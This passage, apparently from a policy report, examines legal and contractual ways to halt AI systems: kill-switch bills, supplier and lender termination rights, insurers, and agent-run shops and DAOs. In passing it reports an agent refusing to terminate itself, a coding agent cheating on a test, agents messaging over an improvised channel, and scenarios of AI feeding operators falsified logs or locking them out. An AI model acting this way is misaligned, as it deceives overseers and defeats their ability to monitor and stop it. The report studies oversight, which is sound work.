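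The maximum fine of $20 million is almost 15 times the daily revenue of a model that earns $500 million a year, the smallest amount that brings a company under the bill. But a model that earns more than $7.3 billion a year takes in more than $20 million a day, so its owner could pay the fine and still have revenue left. DHS can also refer such a company's case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for an order. Defying a court order can lead to much heavier sanctions.

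Companies get 30 days to correct a minor violation or a technical defect without penalty. This grace period is reasonable for a late form, but it is risky if the defect is a switch that does not work. The bill also does not require companies to test their switches before an emergency. DHS could use its general power to investigate, but the bill requires an inspection only after an order.

### Blocking and halting powers in other bills

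*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first introduced in July with the California Republican Jay Obernolte. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy.

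| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Main source of evidence | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After an incident | Companies' incident reports and DHS investigations | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Commerce Department | When a model is dangerous | Independent verification organisations | Sponsor's revision of a House bill |
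| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Before release, by refusing approval | Independent verification organisations | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Before release, or in an emergency | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act would put the burden on the company, as California's driving permits for robotaxis do, by barring it from releasing a model without approval. Wrongly blocking a release would harm users less than wrongly shutting down a model in use, because nobody yet depends on an unreleased model. But licensing before release does not by itself address dangers that appear months later, or a developer's internal use of a model.

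The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing developers' internal use of their models. Government evaluators would test models before developers deployed them, even within the company. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. During those 18 months, officials might therefore be able to stop a model without evaluators in place to advise them on when to do so.

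The original FRONTIER Act would have let officials suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to FAI, a technology think tank that praised the bill. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These thresholds are far higher than those in the AI Kill Switch Act, but they apply to future risk rather than harm that has already happened, so a regulator could in principle act earlier if it could defend its forecast.

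*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) also describes a requirement that large developers report catastrophic risks from models they use internally, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. This requirement would have been useful in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI's agents were already exchanging messages through a channel they had improvised.

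The bills also differ in how much freedom they leave the states. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan instead proposed a federal minimum that would leave stronger state laws in place. The AI Kill Switch Act does not mention state powers to stop AI systems. Lieu accepts that federal rules could replace state ones but has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further, according to Broadband Breakfast.

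### The chances of passing

None of these proposals is law. Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current session ends in early January, when every unfinished bill lapses. That would be unusually fast. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached a full House vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

If the bill lapses, Lieu can reintroduce it in a House that his party controls. On November 18, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. The three broader bills may then compete with his for attention, or one of them may incorporate it. Public concern should help. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause.

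The executive branch has continued to act without Congress. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. These auditors could eventually supply some of the evidence the government would need to order a shutdown.

### Vague triggers

Klaassen and Frazier argue that lawmakers have left unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies precisely who would order one, and it is reasonably clear about what would be shut off when a model runs on its developer's own servers. The bill is weakest on when a shutdown would be justified. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the emergency systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when they detect hazardous conditions. Those systems can use instruments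 to measure conditions such as the pressure in a tank, but no instrument measures whether a model is pursuing an unintended goal.

Supporters can reply that nobody can list in advance every way an AI system might escape control, so a narrow definition might exclude the first real emergency. They can also point to the rules that CISA has to write, but the text requires CISA to update only the definitions of companies and systems. Roll Call reported that the rules would also settle which incidents count, but the definition of an incident would stay as Congress wrote it unless DHS issued its own guidance.

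The proportionality requirement somewhat limits the use of extreme measures for minor incidents. If a coding agent cheats on a test, a worldwide shutdown would be hard to defend in court, though a temporary limit on one feature might be defensible. A better bill would keep the broad definition for mild measures but require evidence of serious danger for a complete shutdown.

Vagueness can also cause an official to act too late. Colgan and colleagues warn that a shutdown may fail because people cannot agree quickly enough that a system is out of control, and that a capable system might deceive the people who have to decide. In their scenario, the agent gives its operator falsified logs, so the operator's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. A deceived company would not know there was anything to report,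 and a company that did know could lawfully wait two weeks while the damage continued.

### Political misuse

A president could use a shutdown power to punish a company that criticised the government or refused to work with it. Some critics suspected this motive behind the order against Anthropic. A lecture published by LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, warns that AI crises will expand presidential emergency powers because courts have deferred to the executive in emergencies from the Civil War to the years after September 11, 2001.

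The bill's supporters can reply, with good reason, that the government can already shut down AI under fewer rules. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the US has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. In announcing the bill, Lieu said the government needed "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. His bill would require the secretary to identify an incident, report it to Congress and defend the order in court, which is much more than the Commerce Department had to do in June.

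The bill amends only the Homeland Security Act, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could keep using export controls instead. The duty to consult two other officials is also a weak check, because the president can dismiss them and the secretary. The bill also exempts from freedom-of-information requests any non-public information that companies submit. There are good reasons to keep security flaws secret, but without this information outsiders might not be able to tell a genuine emergency from a pretext.

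An independent decision-maker would be a better safeguard. For example, the bill could let the secretary stop a model within hours but require a judge's approval to keep it offline for more than a few days.

### Harm to people who depend on the model

A shutdown also affects customers who had nothing to do with the incident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses might be unable to keep operating if a model they rely on becomes unavailable. This happened on a small scale in June, when the Canadian developers at Legion LegalTech lost access to Anthropic's models.

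Supporters can reply that a graduated response need not switch everything off. DHS could suspend only the accounts responsible for an attack. If one ability were the problem, such as writing code that exploits software flaws, the company could disable it and let the system keep answering ordinary questions. CISA must also consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules.

These protections are weaker for an actual order. The instruction to consider critical infrastructure applies to the rules about companies' capabilities, so it does not directly bind a secretary deciding whether to shut down a model. Companies must tell users about an order "to the extent practicable", but not before it takes effect. Customers get no compensation and no right of their own to ask the secretary to reconsider. A hospital that loses a diagnostic tool would have to rely on the model's developer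 to argue its case. The bill could at least require DHS, before ordering a full shutdown, to ask operators of essential services what would fail, unless even an hour's delay would be dangerous.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a broader case against the bill. It opens with a hypothetical rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked its operators out by changing the passwords on its own servers. Ordering the company to shut it down would then help only if the shutdown mechanism worked independently of those servers. The mechanism could also become a target, because a hostile state that gained control of it could disrupt thousands of organisations at once if they all depended on the same model.

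The bill reduces this second danger somewhat by leaving the switch with the company. DHS would order a shutdown but would not have a button that could stop every frontier model. But the bill does not require companies to protect the shutdown mechanism from intruders. CISA would have 180 days to publish standards for shutting down AI systems, and these would be voluntary.

### Acting before a hearing

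Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have to shut down its product before it could contest the evidence. The US Supreme Court upheld a similar process in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), which concerned a law that let federal inspectors immediately stop a mine if it put the public in imminent danger. Mine operators could ask for temporary relief, which the government had to answer within five days, and could then go to court.

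The AI Kill Switch Act has the same five-day period, but it protects companies less. The Supreme Court noted that the mining law and its regulations set specific criteria for an immediate stop, which reduced the risk of mistakes. The AI bill has no comparable criteria for loss of control. The secretary can also reject a company's request by ignoring it, so the company might go to court without knowing why its arguments failed. Congress could fix both problems without slowing the first order by requiring a written summary of the evidence within a day or two and a reasoned answer to any appeal.

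Even in its present form, the appeal would be an improvement for a company in Anthropic's position, because courts can review very little of an export control decision. But the right to sue within 60 days doesn't guarantee a fast judgment. A young company that lost most of its revenue might agree to the government's terms long before the court ruled, even if it had a good case.

### Competitors abroad

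Foreign competition is a stronger objection to licensing, or to limits on how fast capabilities grow, than to an emergency power. Developers in other countries can keep going if the US stops its own models, so US developers could lose their lead in a general slowdown. If one malfunctioning model were stopped for a few weeks, its developer would lose customers, but many of them would probably switch to another US company.

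Moran holds that AI will and should keep advancing while people keep the ability to control it. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill in a statement quoted by Roll Call as a step towards giving people "a foot ready at the brake". Customers may also trust a product more if someone can stop it. But the bill has no clause on foreign competition, and DHS would have little practical power over a model running on servers in another country.

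Some foreign developers do face restrictions, however. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes Chinese rules under which generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register and pass a security assessment before release. Developers must show that their models are reliable, avoid discrimination and uphold "core socialist values". A model could meet the political requirements and still be dangerous, so these rules do not guarantee that China would stop a system in the kind of emergency Lieu has in mind.

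The UK government has so far decided against a shutdown power, rejecting calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026 (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). The quotation in that title expresses the worry that superintelligent systems built in the US would overwhelm Britain whatever it did at home. This worry is fair for models that run on American servers, because a British order could cut off British users but not stop the model. It is less convincing for models that run in British data centers, or for British hospitals and banks that might need to disconnect from a foreign model quickly.

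## Termination rights in contracts with suppliers, customers and lenders

Suppliers, customers and lenders can already use contracts to do much of what the bills in Congress would let officials order. Almost every AI product depends on contracts for computing power, model access or borrowed money. Most of these contracts let one side cut the other off, and rarely require that side to prove anything first.

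### How a contract ends a deployment

If a customer breaks an important promise, its supplier can usually terminate the contract for breach, but it must first give the customer time to fix the problem, often 30 days. Termination for convenience requires notice but no reason. Many contracts also let a party terminate immediately if a change in the law makes it illegal for that party to perform its obligations.

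Suspension is even faster. The supplier cuts off access immediately, but the contract stays in force. Suppliers typically do this because of misuse or a security threat, and they usually need only a reasonable belief that there is a problem. A customer who disagrees has to dispute the suspension while its product is offline.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that build on Claude. The table compares them with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for business customers and with the standard customer agreement that AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, last updated in June. Very large customers often negotiate their own terms, which are rarely public.

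| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract without a reason | Anthropic gives 30 days' notice; the customer can leave at any time | No general right for either side | AWS gives 30 days' notice; the customer can leave at any time |
| Ending it for a serious breach | After 30 days, unless the other side fixes it | After 30 days, unless the other side fixes it | The same, but AWS can act at once if the problem cannot be fixed |
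| Legal grounds | Immediate termination if Anthropic reasonably believes the law forbids the service | Suspension if the law requires it | Immediate termination to comply with the law or a government request |
| Other grounds for suspension | Threats to the service, misuse, much higher costs, loss of a vendor | Breach of the agreement or policies, a security emergency | Security risk, possible liability, breach, non-payment, insolvency |
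| What a suspended customer can expect | Access again once the cause is cured, but no compensation | Reasonable efforts to limit the suspension and restore access promptly | Continued fees and no service credits |

AWS can terminate a contract immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", and a request need not be a legal order. Officials needed an export order to take Fable 5 offline because Anthropic had not agreed to their request. If a smaller developer ran its model on AWS under the standard terms, officials could instead ask AWS to terminate the contract, and AWS could do so without breaching it.

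Customers can expect little compensation if a supplier cuts them off by mistake. All three agreements normally cap each side's liability at the fees from the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. A firm that pays $10,000 a month for a model and loses $2 million of business could recover at most $120,000, and probably much less. Anthropic's terms also require a customer to spend 45 days trying to settle a dispute before starting arbitration, though the customer can ask a court for an urgent order.

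Leaving can also be expensive for a customer. If the customer promised OpenAI a minimum spend, the unpaid part falls due as soon as the contract ends, unless the customer terminated because of OpenAI's breach. A hospital that left only because it doubted a model's safety might have to pay for the rest of the term. OpenAI lets customers terminate if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but they have only five business days to decide after OpenAI tells them about the update.

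### How a stop passes down the chain

Suppose a start-up sells hospitals an app that writes up doctors' notes. The app relies on a model provider, which runs its model on a cloud provider's servers. The cloud provider rents some of those servers from a chip host, a company that owns AI chips and runs them in its data centers. Each supplier in this chain can cut off its customer.

| Who stops the service | Who loses it | A possible reason |
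|---|---|---|
| Chip host | Cloud provider | Unpaid rent |
| Cloud provider | Model provider | A security risk to other customers |
| Model provider | Start-up | A breach of the usage policy |
| Start-up | Hospital | Misuse by the hospital's staff |

When a company near the top of the supply chain cuts off service, everyone below it can lose service too. Anthropic can suspend a customer if a vendor has suspended Anthropic, and AWS can terminate a contract immediately if it loses a technology partner. The hospital could lose its app because of a payment dispute between two companies it has never heard of. No company further down the chain has to check whether the first one was right to act.

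The chain of contracts can also limit a stop to individual users. AWS requires its customers to suspend any user who breaks the rules as soon as they learn of it. OpenAI can ask a business customer to suspend an offending user, and can suspend the user itself if the customer is slow to act. Suppliers have less power over a company that has alternatives. If a model runs on three clouds, losing one may slow it down without taking it offline.

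Some contracts include a wind-down period. The seller terms for AWS's online software store let AWS remove a seller for any reason on 30 days' notice, but the seller must normally keep serving existing subscribers for at least another 90 days. AWS can still end those subscriptions itself.

Model providers have used these rights against competitors. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that Windsurf, a coding tool, had been buying, with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf. Anthropic did this because of press reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had not misused the model, and its customers had no say in the decision. The takeover collapsed in July.

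### Loan covenants

A lender can force an AI company to close by demanding early repayment of a loan. The loan's covenants may require the borrower to keep a minimum amount of cash, reach a certain revenue or supply accurate accounts. If the borrower breaches a covenant and does not fix the breach within any grace period, the lender can declare a default and demand immediate repayment of the whole loan. Lenders often also take rights over the borrower's bank accounts, so they can collect the money without waiting for a court order.

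A company can survive a default because the lender can waive the breach, often in return for a fee or a higher interest rate. The lender may do so if the business is worth more operating than closed. But one default can set off others, because many loan agreements put the borrower in default if it defaults on any other large debt.

Unlike the vague triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act, loan covenants use numbers that both sides agree on in advance and an accountant can check. Some people want to apply the same approach to a model's performance. But the numbers in covenants measure whether the borrower can repay, so a lender may have no right to act against a dangerous model that sells well.

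### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company that promised to make building apps easy, had backing from Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. In October 2024 it borrowed $50 million from Viola Credit, an Israeli lender, according to Silicon Canals. Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025) reported that Viola had taken $37 million from Builder.ai's accounts, leaving $5 million. The amount taken was about three-quarters of the loan and 88% of the company's cash.

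The remaining $5 million was in India, where currency controls restricted its use. When the chief executive, Manpreet Ratia, tried to pay wages from an account in Singapore, creditors seized that money too, according to The Deep Dive's *The Fall of Builder.ai*. On May 20, 2025, he told staff that the senior lenders had declared a default, and the company announced it would begin insolvency proceedings.

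Lower revenue than the company had forecast was one of several factors behind the lenders' decision. Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025) found that the company told lenders to expect sales of $220 million for 2024, and later put the true figure at about $50 million. TechInformed gives $55 million, and adds that the company cut its 2023 figure, originally $180 million. DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse* reported that some booked sales went unpaid for very long periods. Ratia gave no clear reason for the seizure, and Viola did not immediately comment.

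Investors had put roughly ten times as much into Builder.ai as Viola had lent it, but neither they nor the customers whose apps depended on the company could stop the lender. The lenders did not need to show that the software was unsafe or worked badly.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired a law firm to review the allegations, and on September 25 it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

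Microsoft relied on its own business records because its privacy commitments kept it from reading customers' data, including the recordings. The records showed that Israel's defence ministry had used AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft concluded that they supported parts of the report. It did not have to prove in court that mass surveillance had taken place.

The stop took seven weeks and left Microsoft's other contracts with the Israeli military in place, including for cybersecurity. According to The Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. A customer may therefore be able to continue surveillance elsewhere after a cloud provider refuses to take part.

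People outside a contract cannot invoke its termination clause, but they can press a supplier to use it. The Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded had no rights under Microsoft's contract. A review published that May had found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. Journalists later supplied evidence that Microsoft lacked, and some of its employees had protested for months against its work for the Israeli military.

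### Tyndaris v MMWWVWM

A client can usually end the deployment of an AI trading system by telling the manager to stop. The investment firm Tyndaris ran an account for MMWWVWM, a company belonging to the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan. Tyndaris's system, K1, scanned news and social media to judge investors' mood and then traded US stock futures. K1 began trading with Li's money in late 2017. In February 2018 it lost more than $20 million in one day, and MMWWVWM soon stopped the trading.

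The client did not need to know why K1 had lost the money. That question came up only when Tyndaris sued in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees. The client counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do and how well it had tested the system. Tyndaris denied misleading him. No court published a ruling on his allegations, so the case did not settle how much a seller must disclose about an AI system's performance.

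A client's right to stop without giving reasons suits a system like K1. If the client had needed to prove a fault in K1, it might have kept losing money for months while experts studied the code. If a client stops a sound system after one unlucky day, the manager loses only future fees, and the client can hire the manager again.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the wording of a contract. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for defence work banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

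On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude, and Anthropic refused. He had said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the contract's restrictions and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Its main sanction would have been to end the contract, but it would first have had to learn of a breach some other way.

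The Pentagon could have just changed supplier, since federal contracts normally let the government terminate for convenience and Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. Instead, on February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

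A termination right ends one relationship, but Hegseth's measures against Anthropic also made other companies end their relationships with it. He relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The memo relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once it was running on military systems. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. That left its distrust of a company that had criticised it in public. Lin concluded that the designation was unlawful retaliation, though she accepted that the Pentagon was free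 to choose another vendor.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. The majority said the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The statute covers anyone who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority did not require hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

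On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided against Anthropic.

If the September decision stands, a supplier that writes safety limits into a military contract risks much more than losing the contract, so most suppliers would probably drop the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that a vendor's control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for operations. Commanders do need to know that a system will work when they use it. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

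### Whose interests contract rights protect

Parties can use contract rights quickly and with little proof because they agreed to them in advance. These rights also protect the interests of whoever holds them. Viola wanted its money back, and Anthropic did not want to supply a rival. Of the cases described here, only Microsoft's mainly concerned harm to people outside the contract, and Microsoft acted after journalists had exposed the surveillance.

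A supplier's interests sometimes match the public's. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly ban accounts that criminals use for fraud or hacking, partly because these customers bring bad publicity, legal risk and very little revenue. A supplier has much less incentive to cut off a dangerous customer that is also its best one. Amazon, for example, would lose a great deal of promised spending if it cut off Anthropic.

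People who are not parties to a contract generally cannot enforce it. If a chatbot app harms a child, for example, the child's parents cannot make the model provider use its contractual right to suspend the app. English law lets a contract give outsiders enforceable rights, and US law lets some intended beneficiaries enforce a contract, but commercial contracts commonly exclude these rights. A developer could offer outsiders such a right, for example by letting an independent safety body demand a suspension, but it would have little commercial reason to do so unless customers insisted.

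### Clauses that buyers can add

Governments are large customers, so they can write public interests into the contracts they sign. A city that buys an AI system to assess benefit claims could require the supplier to report serious errors within a day. It could also reserve the right to suspend the system while it investigates, and require the supplier to help it return to manual processing. Claimants still could not enforce the contract themselves, but they could complain to the elected council, which can enforce it.

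In March 2025, a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published updated EU model contractual clauses for public bodies that buy AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Using the clauses is voluntary. In the full version, the supplier promises the buyer to meet many of the AI Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and the buyer may audit the supplier. A city can therefore secure these protections by contract before the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems apply.

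The model clauses cover only what is specific to AI, and leave matters such as payment and liability to the main contract. A buyer should therefore check that the main contract lets it suspend or terminate if the supplier breaches the model clauses. The buyer also needs a practical way to get the work done without the AI system. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work may be unable to use even a well-drafted termination right.

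Procurement partly answers the complaint that contracts ignore outsiders. A city can end its own use of a system, but the supplier can go on selling it to everyone else. Small buyers usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Procurement clauses also protect the public only as far as the officials who write them want to, and governments can use their buying power to remove safeguards, as Hegseth did with his order to allow any lawful use.

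### Insurers

Insurers influence AI deployments mainly by deciding what to cover. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold insurance against AI systems performing worse than promised. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a similar policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London. An insurer that would have to pay for a model's mistakes has a good reason to test the model before covering it, and to refuse to renew the policy if the model gets worse. Other insurers want to avoid the risk altogether. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

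A company that loses its insurance can usually keep its model running. But lenders and large customers often require insurance, so losing it may put the company in breach and allow them to terminate their contracts. If the law required insurance to operate an AI system, as it does for cars in most countries, an insurer's refusal alone could keep the system off the market.

Even then, insurers would be a slow check, because policies typically run for a year. Like shareholders, they also have little reason to worry about the worst outcomes, because the policy limit caps what they can lose.

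## Dissolving funds and businesses run by AI

Every company discussed so far is run by people, though in some funds and small businesses, software now makes many of the decisions. In an AI-managed fund, software picks the investments, but a human board can close the fund. In an AI-run shop, an agent handles orders, prices and staffing for a human owner. The extreme case is a legal entity with no human owner or manager. No business is publicly known to operate this way, but lawyers have argued for more than a decade about whether US law already allows it.

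### AI-managed funds

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) pools investors' money and lists its own shares on a stock exchange. Most US ETFs belong to a trust, whose board of trustees can usually liquidate a fund without an investor vote. The trustees do not have to show that the fund's software picked investments badly. They announce a last day of trading, the manager sells the holdings, and the remaining investors receive their share in cash.

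Whether a fund closes often depends more on its fee income than on its returns. AIEQ, an ETF launched in October 2017 that used IBM's Watson to help pick US stocks, charged 0.75% a year. At that rate, a fund with $10 million in assets collects $75,000 a year. If it costs $250,000 a year to run, it needs about $33 million in assets to break even. A small fund may therefore close despite beating the market, while a large one that trails it stays open. AIEQ trailed the S&P 500 over its first five years and stayed open. Two funds from the same period, the Rogers AI Global Macro ETF in New York and Horizons' MIND in Toronto, have closed.

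Hedge funds can close just as easily. Sentient, a San Francisco firm whose software chose its trades, closed its fund in 2018, when it had less than $100 million in assets. The fund had reportedly returned about 4% in 2017 and almost nothing in 2018. The software can still be used in another fund or by a new owner, as with other liquidations.

### Shops run by agents

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model's instructions, which Willison reproduces in *Project Vend*, said it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes for almost nothing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. It became profitable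 in a second phase, with newer models and more elaborate software. Anthropic had also added a second agent as chief executive to pressure the shopkeeper to perform better.

The bankruptcy rule was only a line in a prompt. The two companies controlled the shop and could have closed it while it was solvent or rescued it if it ran out of money.

Andon Labs then opened larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna. By September the shop's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs' Stockholm café, run by a Gemini-based agent called Mona, took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*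 (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In November the café still made fewer than 10 sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

An owner who wanted a profit would probably have closed both by now. Andon Labs keeps them open because it learns from them, so it is under less pressure to close them when they lose money.

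Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input, with harder questions going to "the Board". A reporter quoted by Slashdot thought people had to rubber-stamp everything. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that when the shop dismissed a worker in August, Luna recommended it, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone first had to remind Luna of the attendance policy it had written.

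Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. Its founders signed a three-year lease. They could switch Luna off in minutes, but the rent would still be due and the staff would keep their legal rights.

Lichtenberg also describes a test in which Fortune journalists asked another Andon agent, Vendo, to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and Vendo refused. The refusal is much less worrying than an agent resisting a shutdown by its owner, because the journalists were customers, and a business could not operate for long if it closed whenever a customer asked.

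Andon Labs has since tried giving agents more freedom. It let three leading models start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. All 15 lost money. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* work out as follows:

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
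|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing. If Andon Labs had closed the businesses with the biggest losses, it would have kept some that had done very little. But 77 hours is too short to tell whether any of them could have succeeded.

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, has had better results with existing businesses. Its network of agents, Steve-001, runs three small digital companies that Skyfall bought, and a human owner approves the most important decisions. One company has more than doubled its monthly revenue, another's is 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). After two agents got stuck passing a task back and forth, the network changed its own rules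 to prevent a repeat. An owner who lets agents rewrite their rules should keep a way to stop them that they cannot edit, such as sole control of the bank account.

### Leaving with a share of the money

Ownership is more scattered in a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that manages shared money through smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). Members usually vote with digital tokens or shares. If they hire an AI agent to invest the money, no single owner can dismiss it, but some DAOs let members who disagree withdraw their money.

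Moloch DAO, which started in 2019 to fund work on the Ethereum blockchain, called this right "ragequit". Members can give up shares at any time in exchange for the same proportion of the treasury, unless they voted yes on a proposal that the DAO has not yet processed. The DAO waits for a grace period after each vote before acting, so opponents can leave before it spends their money.

Suppose a DAO has $1 million and 100 shares, each worth $10,000, and votes 60 shares to 40 to pay $300,000 for an AI trading agent. If everyone stays, the treasury falls to $700,000, or $7,000 a share, before any profit from the agent. If the opponents leave before the payment, they take $400,000, and the supporters pay for the agent out of the remaining $600,000, which leaves them with $5,000 a share.

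The purchase can fail if enough members leave. Moloch DAO required no minimum turnout, so holders of 15 shares could win a vote if most members ignored it. If the holders of the other 85 shares left during the grace period, only $150,000 would remain, half the agent's price.

Ragequit requires no evidence and works within minutes. But it protects only the members' money, and an agent that is already running can continue with whatever is left. The right also attracts people with no objection to how the DAO is run. In September 2023, holders of more than half the tokens in Nouns DAO used a similar rule to leave with about $27 million. Many were traders who had bought tokens for less than the tokens' share of the treasury.

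### Liquidation by a market

MetaDAO, a platform for launching and governing crypto projects, lets traders decide what a project does. For each proposal, it opens two markets in the project's token, one for trading as if the proposal passes and one as if it fails. After a few days, the proposal passes if the average price in the first market is higher by a set margin. The platform then cancels the trades in the market for the outcome that did not happen.

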